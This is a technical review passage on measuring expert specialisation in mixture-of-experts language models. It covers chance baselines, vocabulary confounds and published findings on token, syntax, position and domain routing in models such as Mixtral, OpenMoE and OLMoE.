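Mutual information summarises the whole table of experts and labels. Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner (2023), in *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts*, applied it to small image classifiers:

I(expert; label) = H(expert) + H(label) − H(expert, label)

Mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing the expert reveals about the label. It is calculated from entropies, H = −Σ p · log₂ p, using the proportions in the count table. When a language model's router selects more than one expert per token (k > 1), each selection can count as one observation.

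The chance level is zero with unlimited data, but random variation makes the estimate positive in any real sample. For L labels and N independent observations, the bias is roughly

(E − 1)(L − 1) / (2N · ln 2) bits.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues judged their samples large enough that they could ignore the finite-sample bias. In one of their experiments, with five experts, ten digits and 2,000 test images, the bias is about 0.013 bits. With 64 experts, ten domains and 10,000 observations, it is 0.041 bits, enough to hide a weak effect. Using vocabulary entries as labels adds thousands of columns to the table and makes the bias much larger. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the measure gives a direct estimate of the chance level.

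### Pairs of experts

Co-activation is the share of expert i's tokens that expert j also processes:

co-activation(i, j) = N(i, j) / N(i)

When a token is routed to expert i, k − 1 places remain for the other E − 1 experts, so the chance level of co-activation is (k − 1)/(E − 1), or 7/63 ≈ 11.1% in OLMoE. Co-activation also depends on the order of the pair. If expert i runs on 100 tokens, expert j runs on 1,000, and both run on 80 of the same tokens, co-activation is 80% from i to j but 8% from j to i.

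An average over all pairs is useless because it's the same for every router. The values for expert i always sum to k − 1, so their mean equals the chance level. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) reports that, in models that select four of 256 experts, pairs of experts run together on about 0.0002 of tokens, and concludes that selections are largely independent. If that figure is an average over all pairs, as it seems to be, it had to be (4 × 3)/(256 × 255) ≈ 0.00018 whether or not selections were independent. Only the spread around the average, or particular pairs far above it, can reveal experts that tend to be selected together.

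### Consecutive tokens and training checkpoints

Jiang and colleagues measured how often Mixtral repeats an expert from one token to the next. With eight equally likely experts, two tokens share a first choice 1/8, or 12.5%, of the time. For the chance of sharing at least one of two experts, it's easier to start with the chance of sharing none. The second token's first expert avoids both earlier ones with probability 6/8, and its second expert then avoids them with probability 5/7:

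1 − (6/8)(5/7) = 1 − 30/56 ≈ 46%

For other models, the general formula is 1 − C(E − k, k)/C(E, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Uneven loads raise these levels. If one of eight experts is the first choice for 30% of tokens and each of the others for 10%, two unrelated tokens share a first choice 16% of the time (0.3² + 7 × 0.1²). Pairing tokens at random from the same texts gives a baseline that includes this effect.

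Router saturation compares a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through training, with the final model. For each token n, Sₙ(t) is the set of experts that the checkpoint selects and Sₙ(T) is the final model's set:

router saturation(t) = (1/N) · Σₙ |Sₙ(t) ∩ Sₙ(T)| / k

Router saturation is the share of a checkpoint's expert selections that match the final checkpoint's selections on the same data. If the router picks k of E experts for each token, the match expected by chance is k/E. OLMoE reached up to about 60% after 1% of its training. Even at 100%, the router can still be learning, because the gate weights can change while the selections stay the same.

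*DuoMI* (2026) uses the opposite quantity, the fraction of selected experts that change, for models that pass each token through the same layers several times. The overlap formula also works for comparing two serving engines. The name "router saturation" can mislead because the paper on cosine-similarity routing uses it for how evenly the router spreads its scores for a single token.

The table gives the chance levels for three models, assuming equal loads.

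| Measure | Formula for chance | Mixtral | OLMoE | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a domain's or entry's tokens; router saturation | k/E | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| The same, counting only first choices | 1/E | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Co-activation | (k − 1)/(E − 1) | 14.3% | 11.1% | 5.5% |
| Consecutive tokens share a first choice | 1/E | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Consecutive tokens share at least one expert | 1 − C(E − k, k)/C(E, k) | 46% | 68% | 41% |

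### When a domain effect is a vocabulary effect

Texts from different domains contain different words, so a router that responds only to the current word will still send their tokens to different experts. In *What Gets Activated* (2026), for example, the tokens associated with "domain experts" on a broad set of exam questions include "revolution", "hypertension" and "treaty". An expert that receives "treaty" wherever it occurs will look like a specialist in history or law.

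This invented example shows the problem in a layer that selects one of two experts per token:

| Vocabulary entry | Biomedical tokens | Sent to expert 1 | Legal tokens | Sent to expert 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cell | 300 | 270 (90%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| court | 20 | 2 (10%) | 300 | 30 (10%) |
| the | 680 | 340 (50%) | 680 | 340 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 612 (61.2%) | 1,000 | 388 (38.8%) |

Expert 1 receives 61.2% of the biomedical tokens and 38.8% of the legal ones. Chance would be 50%, so its preference for biomedical text is 1.22. The mutual information between expert and domain is 0.037 bits. But every row has the same percentage in both domains, so the router isn't responding to the domain. The gap arises because the word "cell" is more common in biomedical text and "court" is more common in legal text.

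The test is to compare the same vocabulary entries across domains. A researcher can calculate the gap within each row and average the gaps using one set of weights for both domains:

adjusted gap = Σₓ w(x) · [P(i | x, A) − P(i | x, B)]

Here w(x) is the entry's share of the combined text, which is 16% for "cell", 16% for "court" and 68% for "the". The raw gap of 22.4 percentage points falls to zero.

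Now suppose that "the" goes to expert 1 in 70% of biomedical cases and 30% of legal ones. The raw gap becomes 49.6 points and the adjusted gap 27.2. Vocabulary explains the other 22.4 points, and the 27.2 must come from context, because the same word goes to different experts. With many experts, the conditional mutual information I(expert; domain | entry) serves the same purpose. It is zero in the table above, but in real data it needs its own baseline, made by shuffling domain labels within each entry.

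The comparison works only for entries that occur in both domains. When Zhou and colleagues applied this control to neurons, the individual units inside experts, they required entries to appear in all 18 text groups. Only 6 to 11 entries qualified, covering 9% to 16% of the tokens. Comparing two domains at a time keeps more entries, but common function words and punctuation will still dominate. The control is therefore weakest for technical terms, where specialisation by topic may be most likely.

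An adjusted gap isn't necessarily an effect of topic either. "Cell" can mean a unit of tissue or a room in a prison, and "the" may come before different kinds of nouns. The domains may also differ in formatting, sentence length or the words that usually come next. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) controls for the output by comparing routes that lead to the same generated token. When a Qwen model generated the marker that ends its answer, its routes still clustered by which of ten mathematics problems it was solving. This is good evidence that the generated token doesn't determine the route, but the input token could still differ between problems.

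Falke and colleagues deliberately made vocabulary and domain coincide. Their domains are Wikipedia articles in eight languages, chosen for their different scripts, and they calculate purity only on tokens that a classifier could confidently assign to one language. This suits their purpose of comparing training methods, but either routing by domain or routing by vocabulary could produce high purity in this setup.

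### Counting selections or summing gate weights

All the measures so far count an expert with a gate weight of 0.02 as much as one with 0.90. A researcher can instead sum the gate weights and divide by the total for the domain:

weighted share(i, D) = Σₙ gᵢ(n) / Σₙ Σⱼ gⱼ(n)

Here n runs over the domain's tokens, and gᵢ(n) is zero if expert i doesn't run. The chance level is 1/E.

Selection counts and summed weights can give opposite results. Suppose a router that renormalises its weights selects an expert for 40% of code tokens with a weight of 0.05, and for 20% of prose tokens with a weight of 0.30. The expert is selected twice as often for code, but its summed weight per token is three times as high for prose (0.06 versus 0.02). OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE don't renormalise, so tokens for which the router assigns high probability to the selected experts dominate the sum unless the researcher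 first divides each token's weights by their total.

Zhou and colleagues used both methods on six models to test whether experts that hold many of a domain's important neurons also receive more of that domain's text. For Qwen1.5-MoE, the median correlation was 0.37 with counts and 0.66 with summed weights. For the other five models, the two results differed by less than 0.03. Calculating both is worthwhile because the choice can greatly affect the result for some models, even if it hardly matters for others.

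Neither method measures how much an expert contributes. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) point out in *The Expert Strikes Back* that a selected expert may output a vector close to zero.

### Rare tokens and repeated documents

Vocabulary specialisation is unreliable for rare entries. If the router sends an entry to one expert 75% of the time, there is about a 6% chance that ten occurrences will all go to that expert, making the entry appear perfectly specialised. A vocabulary with tens of thousands of entries will contain many such cases. Muennighoff and colleagues excluded entries with fewer than ten occurrences from their list of specialised tokens, while *OpenMoE* required more than 128 in its analysis of routing variation. At a true share of 50%, the standard error of the measured share is about 16 percentage points with ten independent occurrences and 4 points with 128.

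Occurrences are rarely independent, however. "Daisy" appears in the list for one OLMoE expert, next to "daughter", "father" and "wife". If most of its occurrences came from a single story, they would be closer to one observation than to ten. The same problem affects domains, because tokens in a document share an author, a subject and a format. A standard approximation for the loss of information is

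effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of tokens per document and ρ is the correlation between tokens in the same document. With 100 documents of 500 tokens and a correlation of only 0.02, 50,000 tokens are worth about 4,600 independent ones.

Resampling whole documents shows how much the routing measures depend on the particular documents used. Zhou and colleagues drew 64 documents per domain at random, with replacement, and recalculated the measures. They did this 200 times to see how much the results varied.

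Training and test splits should also keep documents whole. In *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024) trained a classifier to predict a word's part of speech from its experts, but split the data by token. One fragment of a word could be in the training data and another in the test data, which may have made the test easier.

### Averaging over layers and testing many experts

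The same expert number refers to unrelated experts in different layers, so a researcher should calculate the measure within each layer before averaging. The average can still hide a strong effect in one layer. In a model with 16 layers, a preference of 4 in one layer and 1 in the others averages 1.19. Reporting only the highest of the 16 values tends to overstate the effect, because the values are noisy.

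Choosing the best experts inflates results in the same way. For each part of speech, Antoine and colleagues rank the experts by how many of its tokens they process, and report the share that goes to the top k. They compare this share with k/E, which is too low a baseline for experts chosen after looking at the data. If a layer sends each of 20 tokens to one of eight experts at random, the busiest expert will typically receive about five, or 25%, although k/E is 12.5%. This bias is small for common parts of speech in their sample of 116,379 tokens, but uneven loads also inflate the scores. If two experts in a Mixtral layer each receive 20% of all selections, every part of speech will score at least 40% against a baseline of 25%, even if the router ignores grammar. Shuffling the part-of-speech labels gives a fairer baseline. Choosing the experts on one set of documents and measuring them on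 another removes the selection bias, but not the effect of uneven loads.

OLMoE has 1,024 experts across its 16 layers. Testing each for a preference for any of ten domains takes 10,240 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold, about 512 would be significant by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the results a researcher reports. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 times its rank divided by m, and treats all the results up to that point as significant. Zhou and colleagues applied it across all domains, layers and experts of a model together when they looked for experts with unusually many neurons tied to one domain.

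The correction can't fix p-values that treat correlated tokens as independent. Shuffling domain labels between whole documents gives more reliable p-values. Very large samples also make trivial differences statistically significant. With a million independent tokens per domain, shares of 12.5% and 12.7% differ by more than four standard errors, although the router uses the expert almost equally often in both domains.

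## Routing by token identity, syntax and position

Researchers first looked for specialisation by reading the tokens that each expert received. Their examples suggested that experts divide words by spelling, grammar or type more than by subject. Later researchers measured this pattern and disagreed about how much the surrounding text can change it.

### Readable experts in an encoder

*ST-MoE* (2022) describes a model whose encoder and decoder each have six routed layers of 32 experts. During training, the decoder had to produce words removed from web text, and a numbered placeholder called a sentinel token marked each gap in the input. The researchers passed a batch of text through the trained model and inspected the expert assignments by hand.

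In every encoder layer, at least one expert specialised in sentinel tokens. Some other encoder experts mostly received punctuation, articles and conjunctions, verbs, proper names, or numbers. One expert in an early layer received words for colour and position, such as "dark", "upper" and "inner". In a multilingual version of the model, one expert handled both the English "for" and the French "pour", and the researchers found no experts for single languages. Many experts had no clear pattern, and the researchers selected these examples from among them all, so the list doesn't show how common experts with a clear pattern are.

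They found no meaningful specialisation in the decoder. To compare it with the encoder, they calculated the entropy of sentinel-token routing in each layer. An even spread over 32 experts has an entropy of about 3.5 (in natural logarithms). Entropy ranged from 1.2 to 2.2 in the encoder layers and was 3.4 in all six decoder layers. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of experts, which is between three and nine in the encoder and about 30 in the decoder.

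*ST-MoE* suggests that the training set-up caused this difference. Training balanced the experts' loads within groups of 2,048 tokens in the encoder but only 456 in the decoder, and sentinels made up a larger share of the decoder's tokens. If a small group is mostly one kind of token, the balancing loss pushes the router to spread that kind over many experts. This explanation is untested, but later decoder-only models do show strong patterns, so decoders can specialise.

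Lists of an expert's tokens can also miss patterns that depend on the neighbouring word. For BASE Layers, another design from that period, the review by Fedus and colleagues describes experts by the tokens that most often come just before the ones they process. The review also warns that when no specialisation is visible, there may be no useful pattern, or the pattern may be hard to see.

### Mixtral and repeated choices

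Jiang and colleagues checked whether Mixtral's experts specialize by subject, using validation text from the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. They calculated each expert's share of the selections at the first, sixteenth and last layers, which they number 0, 15 and 31.

At all three layers, the share of tokens sent to each expert was very similar for ArXiv papers, PubMed biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only DM Mathematics, a set of synthetic exercises, had a slightly different distribution, mainly at the first and last layers. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the exercises' narrow range of language. Their explanation is consistent with where the difference appeared, because the hidden state is closest to the input word at the first layer and to the predicted word at the last.

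In 2026, Lasy and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with about ten million tokens from 16 Pile subsets. Tokens from most subsets went to most experts no more often than tokens from the corpus as a whole. However, an expert could receive the same share of tokens from two subsets even if it received chemical terms from one and logical terms from the other.

Jiang and colleagues also coloured individual tokens by their first-choice expert in samples of Python, mathematics and English. The tokens within a word such as "self" in Python or "Question" in English often went to the same expert. Indentation in code always went to the same experts, particularly at the first and last layers. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the router's behaviour has some syntactic structure, but the evidence is thin because it comes from a few short samples judged by eye.

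Their strongest numerical result concerns neighbouring tokens. The table shows how often consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert, and how often they shared at least one of their two experts.

| Source | Layer 0: same first choice | Layer 0: at least one shared | Layer 15: same first choice | Layer 15: at least one shared | Layer 31: same first choice | Layer 31: at least one shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
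| Chance | 12.5% | 46% | 12.5% | 46% | 12.5% | 46% |
| DM Mathematics | 14.1% | 44.9% | 28.4% | 67.0% | 19.7% | 44.5% |
| GitHub | 14.9% | 49.9% | 28.1% | 66.9% | 19.7% | 49.2% |
| ArXiv | 14.0% | 46.5% | 27.9% | 62.3% | 22.7% | 52.9% |
| StackExchange | 13.6% | 48.2% | 27.2% | 64.6% | 23.6% | 53.6% |
| Gutenberg | 13.9% | 49.5% | 26.1% | 63.1% | 26.3% | 52.2% |
| PhilPapers | 13.6% | 46.9% | 25.3% | 61.9% | 22.1% | 51.3% |
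| PubMed Abstracts | 14.2% | 48.6% | 24.6% | 61.6% | 22.0% | 51.8% |
| Wikipedia | 14.4% | 49.8% | 23.6% | 62.1% | 25.3% | 51.8% |

Repeats are close to chance at the first layer but about twice as common at layer 15 when only first choices count. Runs of identical tokens, such as spaces in code, probably explain little of this increase, because they would raise the repeat rate most at the first layer, where the router's input is closest to the token itself. A better explanation is that attention has given neighbouring tokens some of the same information by the middle of the model. Uneven loads could also produce a repeat rate of 28%, but only if the imbalance were severe, for instance if one expert were the first choice for about half of all tokens.

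Developers have used these repeats to run Mixtral on machines with little GPU memory. *In-depth Analysis on Caching and Pre-fetching in Mixture of Experts Offloading* (2025) explains that a program can keep recently used experts in fast memory in case the next token needs them. The paper's sample run still has many cases where the next token needed an expert that wasn't in fast memory. This is expected, since even at layer 15 the router's first-choice expert changes from one token to the next more than 70% of the time.

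### The same token, the same expert

The paper on OpenMoE, an open family of decoder-only models, makes the strongest claim about token identity. It mainly studies a version with eight billion parameters and 32 experts per routed layer, two of which process each token. This version was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Most of the paper's plots show the third routed layer, because it found no significant differences between layers.

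*OpenMoE* reports that each of a few sample tokens went mostly to a small number of experts, even in very different contexts. For example, "ed" can end "preferred" or "led", and "an" can be a word or the start of "another". The developers called this context-independent specialisation and concluded that the router chooses experts simply by token ID.

Related word forms seem to share experts. Expert 30's top tokens include "have", "has" and "had", and expert 31's include "can", "will" and "would". The developers attribute expert 21's apparent preference for code and mathematics to top tokens such as "=", "and" and the line break, which are more frequent in those texts. They also found clearer differences between languages, which they attribute to different languages mostly using different token IDs.

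The developers then compared checkpoints from different stages of training. The tokens "ed" and "an" each kept almost the same preferred experts across checkpoints, even though the developers had changed the training objective and greatly reduced the share of code in the training data. They infer that the router learns its preferences around the warm-up stage, at the start of training. They reason that once an expert has learned to handle a token, sending that token elsewhere would increase the loss, so training would push the router back to the first expert.

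This evidence doesn't establish when the preferences formed. The developers released checkpoints 200 billion tokens apart, and if the comparison used only these, the earliest came almost a fifth of the way through training. OLMoE's router saturation, the share of expert choices that match the final model's, provides a finer test. It was up to about 60% after 1% of training, so many choices had yet to change.

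The developers also plotted token routing in two other models. DeepSeek-MoE's experts showed the same clear preference for particular token IDs, but Mixtral's didn't. The developers suggest that Mistral AI built Mixtral by copying the feed-forward blocks of a finished dense model, a method called upcycling. The experts would then have started out nearly identical, in a model that had already learned to use context. The source for the upcycling claim is a post on X, so this explanation is speculative.

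If a router only follows token IDs, it doesn't need the surrounding context. *OpenMoE* therefore proposes removing the trainable router after warm-up, and DeepSeek-V4's first three layers now select experts from a fixed table. The fact that a fixed table works in early layers doesn't show that learned routers deeper in the model behave like tables.

### Position preferences and full experts

The same paper plots expert choices by position and finds that the router chooses some experts more often at certain positions. Tokens at neighbouring positions also tend to go to similar experts. The developers point out that position is one of the inputs to a token's representation, so the router could respond to it.

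The plots can't separate position from content, because different words occur at different places in a text. Documents often open with titles or names, and code may begin with import statements. OpenMoE also uses rotary position embeddings, which act inside attention, so position can affect the router only through attention's output. A better test would compare routing for the same token ID at different positions, with similar words before it.

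*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) shows that the hidden state of a text's first token can be extremely far from those of the other tokens. A study of position should therefore analyse the first token separately, because this one outlier may otherwise look like a general effect of being early in the text.

*What Gets Activated* examines relative position within a sentence in Mixtral, DeepSeek and Qwen models. It divides each input into five equal parts and counts the tokens that activate at least one "driver expert", its term for experts with a strong causal effect on the output. The middle part had the fewest such tokens. The paper suggests that tokens in the middle matter less to the sentence's structure. But beginnings and ends also contain different words and more punctuation, so position and vocabulary could both be responsible, as with OpenMoE.

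OpenMoE is also more likely to drop late tokens for a reason unrelated to learned preferences. Like *Switch Transformers*, it caps the number of tokens each expert can process, and earlier tokens fill the places first. The dropped tokens then skip the expert.

Suppose the router selects expert 5 for 20% of the tokens throughout a 1,000-token text, but the expert can process only 100 tokens. It will reach that limit at around token 500. The router's selections will show a constant rate of 20%, but a record of the tokens the expert processed will show 20% in the first half of the text and zero in the second. Anyone who analysed only the processed tokens could mistake the capacity limit for a preference for early positions.

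*OpenMoE* found that the model dropped few tokens from ordinary training text, even after position 1,500, but many from multilingual text and from instructions and conversations. The developers explain that training had balanced the experts' loads on the original mixture of text, so a different mixture overloaded some experts. Fine-tuning on conversations made no significant difference. Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE normally drop no tokens, but when the OpenMoE developers imposed a capacity limit on them, they also tended to drop late tokens.

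The developers suspect that these drops hurt the chat version of OpenMoE in the second turn of MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations. Its average score fell from 4.69 in the first turn to 3.26 in the second, while the score of OpenLLaMA-3B, a dense model, fell only from 4.36 to 3.62. Other differences between the models might also explain the larger fall.

### Parts of speech

In 2024, Antoine and colleagues tested the syntactic pattern on six open models. They used 5,000 English sentences from OntoNotes, a corpus in which each word has a part-of-speech label such as noun, verb or punctuation. If the tokeniser split a word, they gave each fragment the word's label.

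For each model, they averaged the share of routing going to the k busiest experts over all layers and parts of speech. Their probe, a small neural network classifier, predicted a token's part of speech from its routing path, the list of experts selected for it across all layers.

| Model | Probe accuracy, all selected experts | Probe accuracy, first choices only | Share to the k busiest experts | Expected with even routing | Ratio |
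|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.89 | 0.88 | 48.5% | 12.5% | 3.9 |
| DBRX | 0.86 | 0.83 | 51.9% | 25.0% | 2.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 50.2% | 25.0% | 2.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.82 | 0.79 | 38.9% | 6.7% | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-MoE 16B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 43.6% | 9.4% | 4.6 |
| OLMoE | 0.75 | 0.72 | 48.8% | 12.5% | 3.9 |

All six models have shares at least twice as high as even routing would produce, although uneven loads and choosing the busiest experts after the fact inflate these ratios somewhat. Mixtral has the lowest ratio, which fits *OpenMoE*'s finding that its token preferences are weaker. But the ratio can't exceed 4 in Mixtral, compared with 15 in Qwen1.5-MoE, so the ranking is a poor guide to how strongly each model specialises.

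Some layers specialise much more than the average. In Phi-3.5-MoE's most specialised layer for punctuation, the two busiest experts received 84.5% of punctuation tokens. The highest share in any layer was about 61% for nouns, 62% for verbs and 58% for adjectives. Antoine and colleagues also retrained the probe after removing either the first or the last layers from the path. In DBRX, DeepSeek-MoE and Phi-3.5-MoE, removing the first layers reduced accuracy more, so routing in the early layers of these models carries more information about a token's part of speech than routing in the last layers.

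The probe's errors make linguistic sense. It often confused symbols with punctuation or numbers, and adjectives and adverbs with nouns or verbs. The probe was least accurate on OLMoE, possibly because of how its input was encoded. It seems to have received the experts' numbers as numerical values, which places expert 7 between experts 6 and 8 even though the numbering is arbitrary. This would be a greater handicap in a model with 64 experts than in one with eight.

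A baseline that ignores the routing and always chooses a word's most common part of speech is right 91% of the time, more often than any of the probes. Antoine and colleagues argue that the probe has the harder task because it never sees the word. However, a routing path can reveal the word. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) recovered 91.2% of tokens in short texts from expert selections alone. The part-of-speech probe may therefore work by identifying words, which wouldn't require the router to represent grammar separately.

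Testing words with two grammatical roles would distinguish routing by syntax from routing by token identity. "Record" can be a noun or a verb, so the word's identity alone isn't enough for a probe to predict its role from the routing path. A score averaged over all tokens doesn't isolate such cases. A 2025 survey, *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models*, nevertheless reports as an empirical finding that token routing aligns with categories such as nouns and verbs.

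Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, ruled out word frequency as an alternative explanation to syntax. Function words such as "the" and "were" are very common, so a router that separated common words from rare ones would seem to recognise grammar. They compared 15 pairs of function and content words with similar frequencies, and the router still separated the two types at every layer. Grouping words by syntax also fitted the routing better than grouping them by frequency, increasingly so in deeper layers. Their models have only 76 to 84 million parameters and an unusual router based on cosine similarity, so this is weak evidence about large models. Whether a word is a function or content word also depends mostly on the word itself, so the comparison doesn't show that the router is sensitive to context.

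### The same token in different contexts

A direct test of context-independent routing must compare the experts selected for the same token in different contexts. Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues did this in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026), using a Qwen3.5 model with 40 layers that selects eight of 256 experts. From a single prompt for a sorting function in C, they generated 851 complete programs that branched off from one another and recorded the experts through SGLang.

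They compiled the programs and grouped those that produced identical machine instructions. Almost all the differences within the groups they examined were comments and blank lines. They then aligned the programs and compared the expert sets at matching positions using Jaccard similarity, the number of shared experts divided by the number of distinct experts in the two sets combined. Two sets of eight experts that share six have a similarity of 6/10, or 0.6. For random sets, the value is about 0.016.

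| Layer (from 0) | Same token, equivalent programs | Same token, different programs | Different tokens, equivalent programs | Different tokens, different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.828 | 0.709 | 0.087 | 0.101 |
| 8 | 0.664 | 0.495 | 0.177 | 0.190 |
| 14 | 0.618 | 0.485 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 20 | 0.597 | 0.437 | 0.212 | 0.194 |
| 34 | 0.666 | 0.483 | 0.116 | 0.156 |
| 38 | 0.616 | 0.401 | 0.207 | 0.118 |
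| Mean, all layers | 0.649 | 0.483 | 0.179 | 0.175 |

Token identity is the strongest influence at every layer in the table. Even at layer 14, where different tokens are most alike, occurrences of the same token in different programs are more than twice as similar as different tokens are. But a token's experts also change with context. Its similarity across programs is well below 1 even at the first layer, because attention adds information from other tokens before the router runs. By the middle layers, the same token in different programs shares only about five of its eight experts.

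Rounding is unlikely to explain a change of this size, since Ma and colleagues found that only 1.6% of individual expert choices differed between two engines. Hayashi and colleagues also followed 20 pairs of programs after they branched. The similarity for identical tokens fell from 0.578 just after the branch to 0.294 after 200 steps, as the contexts diverged. By then only 2% of positions had the same token in both programs, so the later figure is based on few comparisons.

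The evidence that context leads different tokens to similar experts is weaker. Hayashi and colleagues describe a similarity of 0.223 as 14 times the random level, but their baseline assumes that all 256 experts have equal loads. At layer 14, one expert processed 67% of all token positions. Two unrelated positions would both use that expert about 45% of the time (0.67²), whereas with equal loads they would share only 0.25 experts on average, counting all 256. A baseline that accounted for the uneven loads would be considerably higher, though similarity might still rise from the first layer to the middle.

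Wang and colleagues found the same trend in gpt-oss-20b. They compared the experts chosen for "apple" in everyday and programming contexts, and for a six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts. In both cases, the experts overlapped heavily in the first layer but less in later ones. These are only two examples, but they also shuffled or reversed the tokens of 16 web texts and found that the routers' highest softmax scores fell. A router that responded only to token IDs would have given the same scores, because the tokens were the same.

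Some older and more limited evidence also suggests that early layers route more by token identity. In *MoEUT* (2024), a model that reuses the same experts at different depths, each token used a less varied set of experts in early layers than in later ones. In OLMoE, Herbst and colleagues found two phases of sorting, one early in the network and a more intensive one in the middle. Experts in OLMoE's late layers increasingly promoted narrow sets of output tokens. For instance, an expert that closes LaTeX brackets may receive tokens from any subject.

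But routing in deep layers isn't always more sensitive to the text. Wang and colleagues found that the later layers of gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage about Wimbledon. The experts diverged once the model began answering the question. The researchers suspect the overlap occurs because gpt-oss always starts its answers with similar tokens, so the last layers prepare for the same output whatever the prompt. ERNIE-4.5-21B, a model without reasoning training, showed no comparable overlap. An analysis of prompts alone can therefore miss differences that appear during generation.

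Token identity still strongly affects routing in newer models, but the claim that context hardly matters doesn't hold for them. It's less clear why OpenMoE looked so different. Wang and colleagues blame insufficient training but didn't test this. Hayashi and colleagues suggest that OpenMoE's developers missed the effect of context because they showed only one layer. But OpenMoE has a router in only every sixth layer, so the layer they showed, the third with a router, must lie between the 13th and 18th layers, which isn't near the start of the model. How the developers summarised the data may matter at least as much.

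### Why consistent routing doesn't mean that the router ignores meaning

*OpenMoE*'s plots combine all occurrences of a token, which can completely hide an effect of context. Suppose a layer selects two of 32 experts for each token. It always sends "bank" to expert 4, and also to expert 9 when the word refers to a river or expert 2 when it refers to money. If both senses are equally common, the plot shows expert 4 at 100%, experts 9 and 2 at 50% each, and the other 29 at zero. This looks like a strong preference for a few fixed experts, even though the word's meaning always determines the second expert.

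The choice of tokens also matters. "Ed" and "an" have a grammatical role but little meaning of their own, so context can't change their meaning much. Ambiguous words would be a fairer test. A router that sends "have", "has" and "had" to the same expert has grouped them by more than spelling, and *OpenMoE* itself describes the clusters as tokens with similar low-level semantics. Its evidence supports at most the narrower claim that the router makes little use of context.

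A change in a word's experts between contexts also doesn't establish that routing depends on meaning. Ternovtsii and Bilak report that "bank" shared only 14% of its experts between "muddy river bank" and "The central bank" at the first of three routing steps, and they call the routing genuinely semantic. But the words just before "bank" also differ, and with only one pair of phrases, we can't tell whether the wording or the meaning caused the change. The "apple" example has the same weakness.

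A stronger test would use many sentences for each sense of a word, with the word at the same position and similar words just before it. The researcher would measure how much the experts selected for the word overlap between sentences that use the same sense, and between sentences that use different senses. If the overlap is higher within a sense, meaning affects routing beyond the effect of a change in wording. If both overlaps are equally low, the router responds to context, but there is no evidence that it distinguishes the senses.

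Even if a token always went to the same experts, context could still affect the layer's output. The gate weights can vary, as they do in DeepSeek-V4's table-driven layers. The experts also receive a hidden state that already contains information from the surrounding words, so they can produce different outputs for the two senses of "bank".

The information a router responds to may also depend on how much text it routes at once. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) cites 2024 work by Fan and colleagues that compared routing each token separately with sending a whole sequence to the same expert. Experts often specialised in shallow syntactic features under token-level routing, while sequence-level routing encouraged specialisation by subject.

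## Routing by topic, domain and language

Mixtral sends biology abstracts and philosophy papers to its experts in almost the same proportions, and a token's identity strongly affects its route in most models researchers have examined. But OLMoE uses some experts far more for one source of text than for another. Evidence also suggests that several newer models process the same common tokens differently in different kinds of text.

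### Domains in OLMoE and Mixtral

*OLMoE* compares how OLMoE and Mixtral route text from sources such as GitHub, arXiv, Wikipedia, books and C4, a general web crawl. It measures the share of each source's tokens that goes to each expert. By chance, that share would be 12.5% in OLMoE and 25% in Mixtral.

Many of OLMoE's experts processed well above or below this share of a particular source's tokens. In the first layer, one expert processed nearly 100% of arXiv tokens. In layer 7 (counting from zero), GitHub and arXiv text often activated the same experts. Routing was much more even for C4, which mixes many kinds of text. Mixtral's experts each processed close to 25% of the tokens from every source in every layer.

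Vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain the arXiv result. An expert that processes nearly every arXiv token must also process the commas and the word "the" in those papers. If the router sent these tokens to the same expert everywhere, that expert would also process a large part of C4, where the paper reports that tokens are spread fairly evenly across experts. Something about the surrounding text, perhaps its LaTeX formatting, must have affected the router's choice.

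Vocabulary explains much of the routing in layer 7. The table lists input tokens from C4 and how often the router ranked the given expert first for each one. The chance level is 1.6%.

| Expert in layer 7 | Input tokens and share sent to this expert | Apparent pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Jesus 98%, pray 81%, Quran 80%, Spirit 66% | religion |
| 37 | Sunday 100%, Christmas 100%, rugby 100% | dates and sport |
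| 43 | Armenian 100%, Iraq 95%, Saudi 90%, Egypt 86% | places |
| 3 | brother 91%, daughter 78%, father 72% | family |
| 4 | sq 89%, YR 63%, PCR 46% | measurement |
| 23 | Therefore 55%, So 46%, But 38% | connecting words |

Expert 3 was one of the three busiest experts in this layer for books, while expert 4 was rarely used for them. *OLMoE* attributes both patterns to vocabulary, since family words are common in fiction and units of measurement are common in papers and code, and concludes that domain and vocabulary specialisation are closely linked. But "Jesus" and "Quran" are spelled nothing alike, so at least the words routed to expert 7 are grouped by meaning, even if the rest of the sentence does not affect the routing.

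The link between tokens and experts was stronger in later layers, and stronger in OLMoE than in Mixtral. Among the vocabulary entries that expert 0 received at least eight times in GitHub text, it processed practically every occurrence of about 40%. The eight-occurrence threshold excludes most of the entries that the expert rarely receives.

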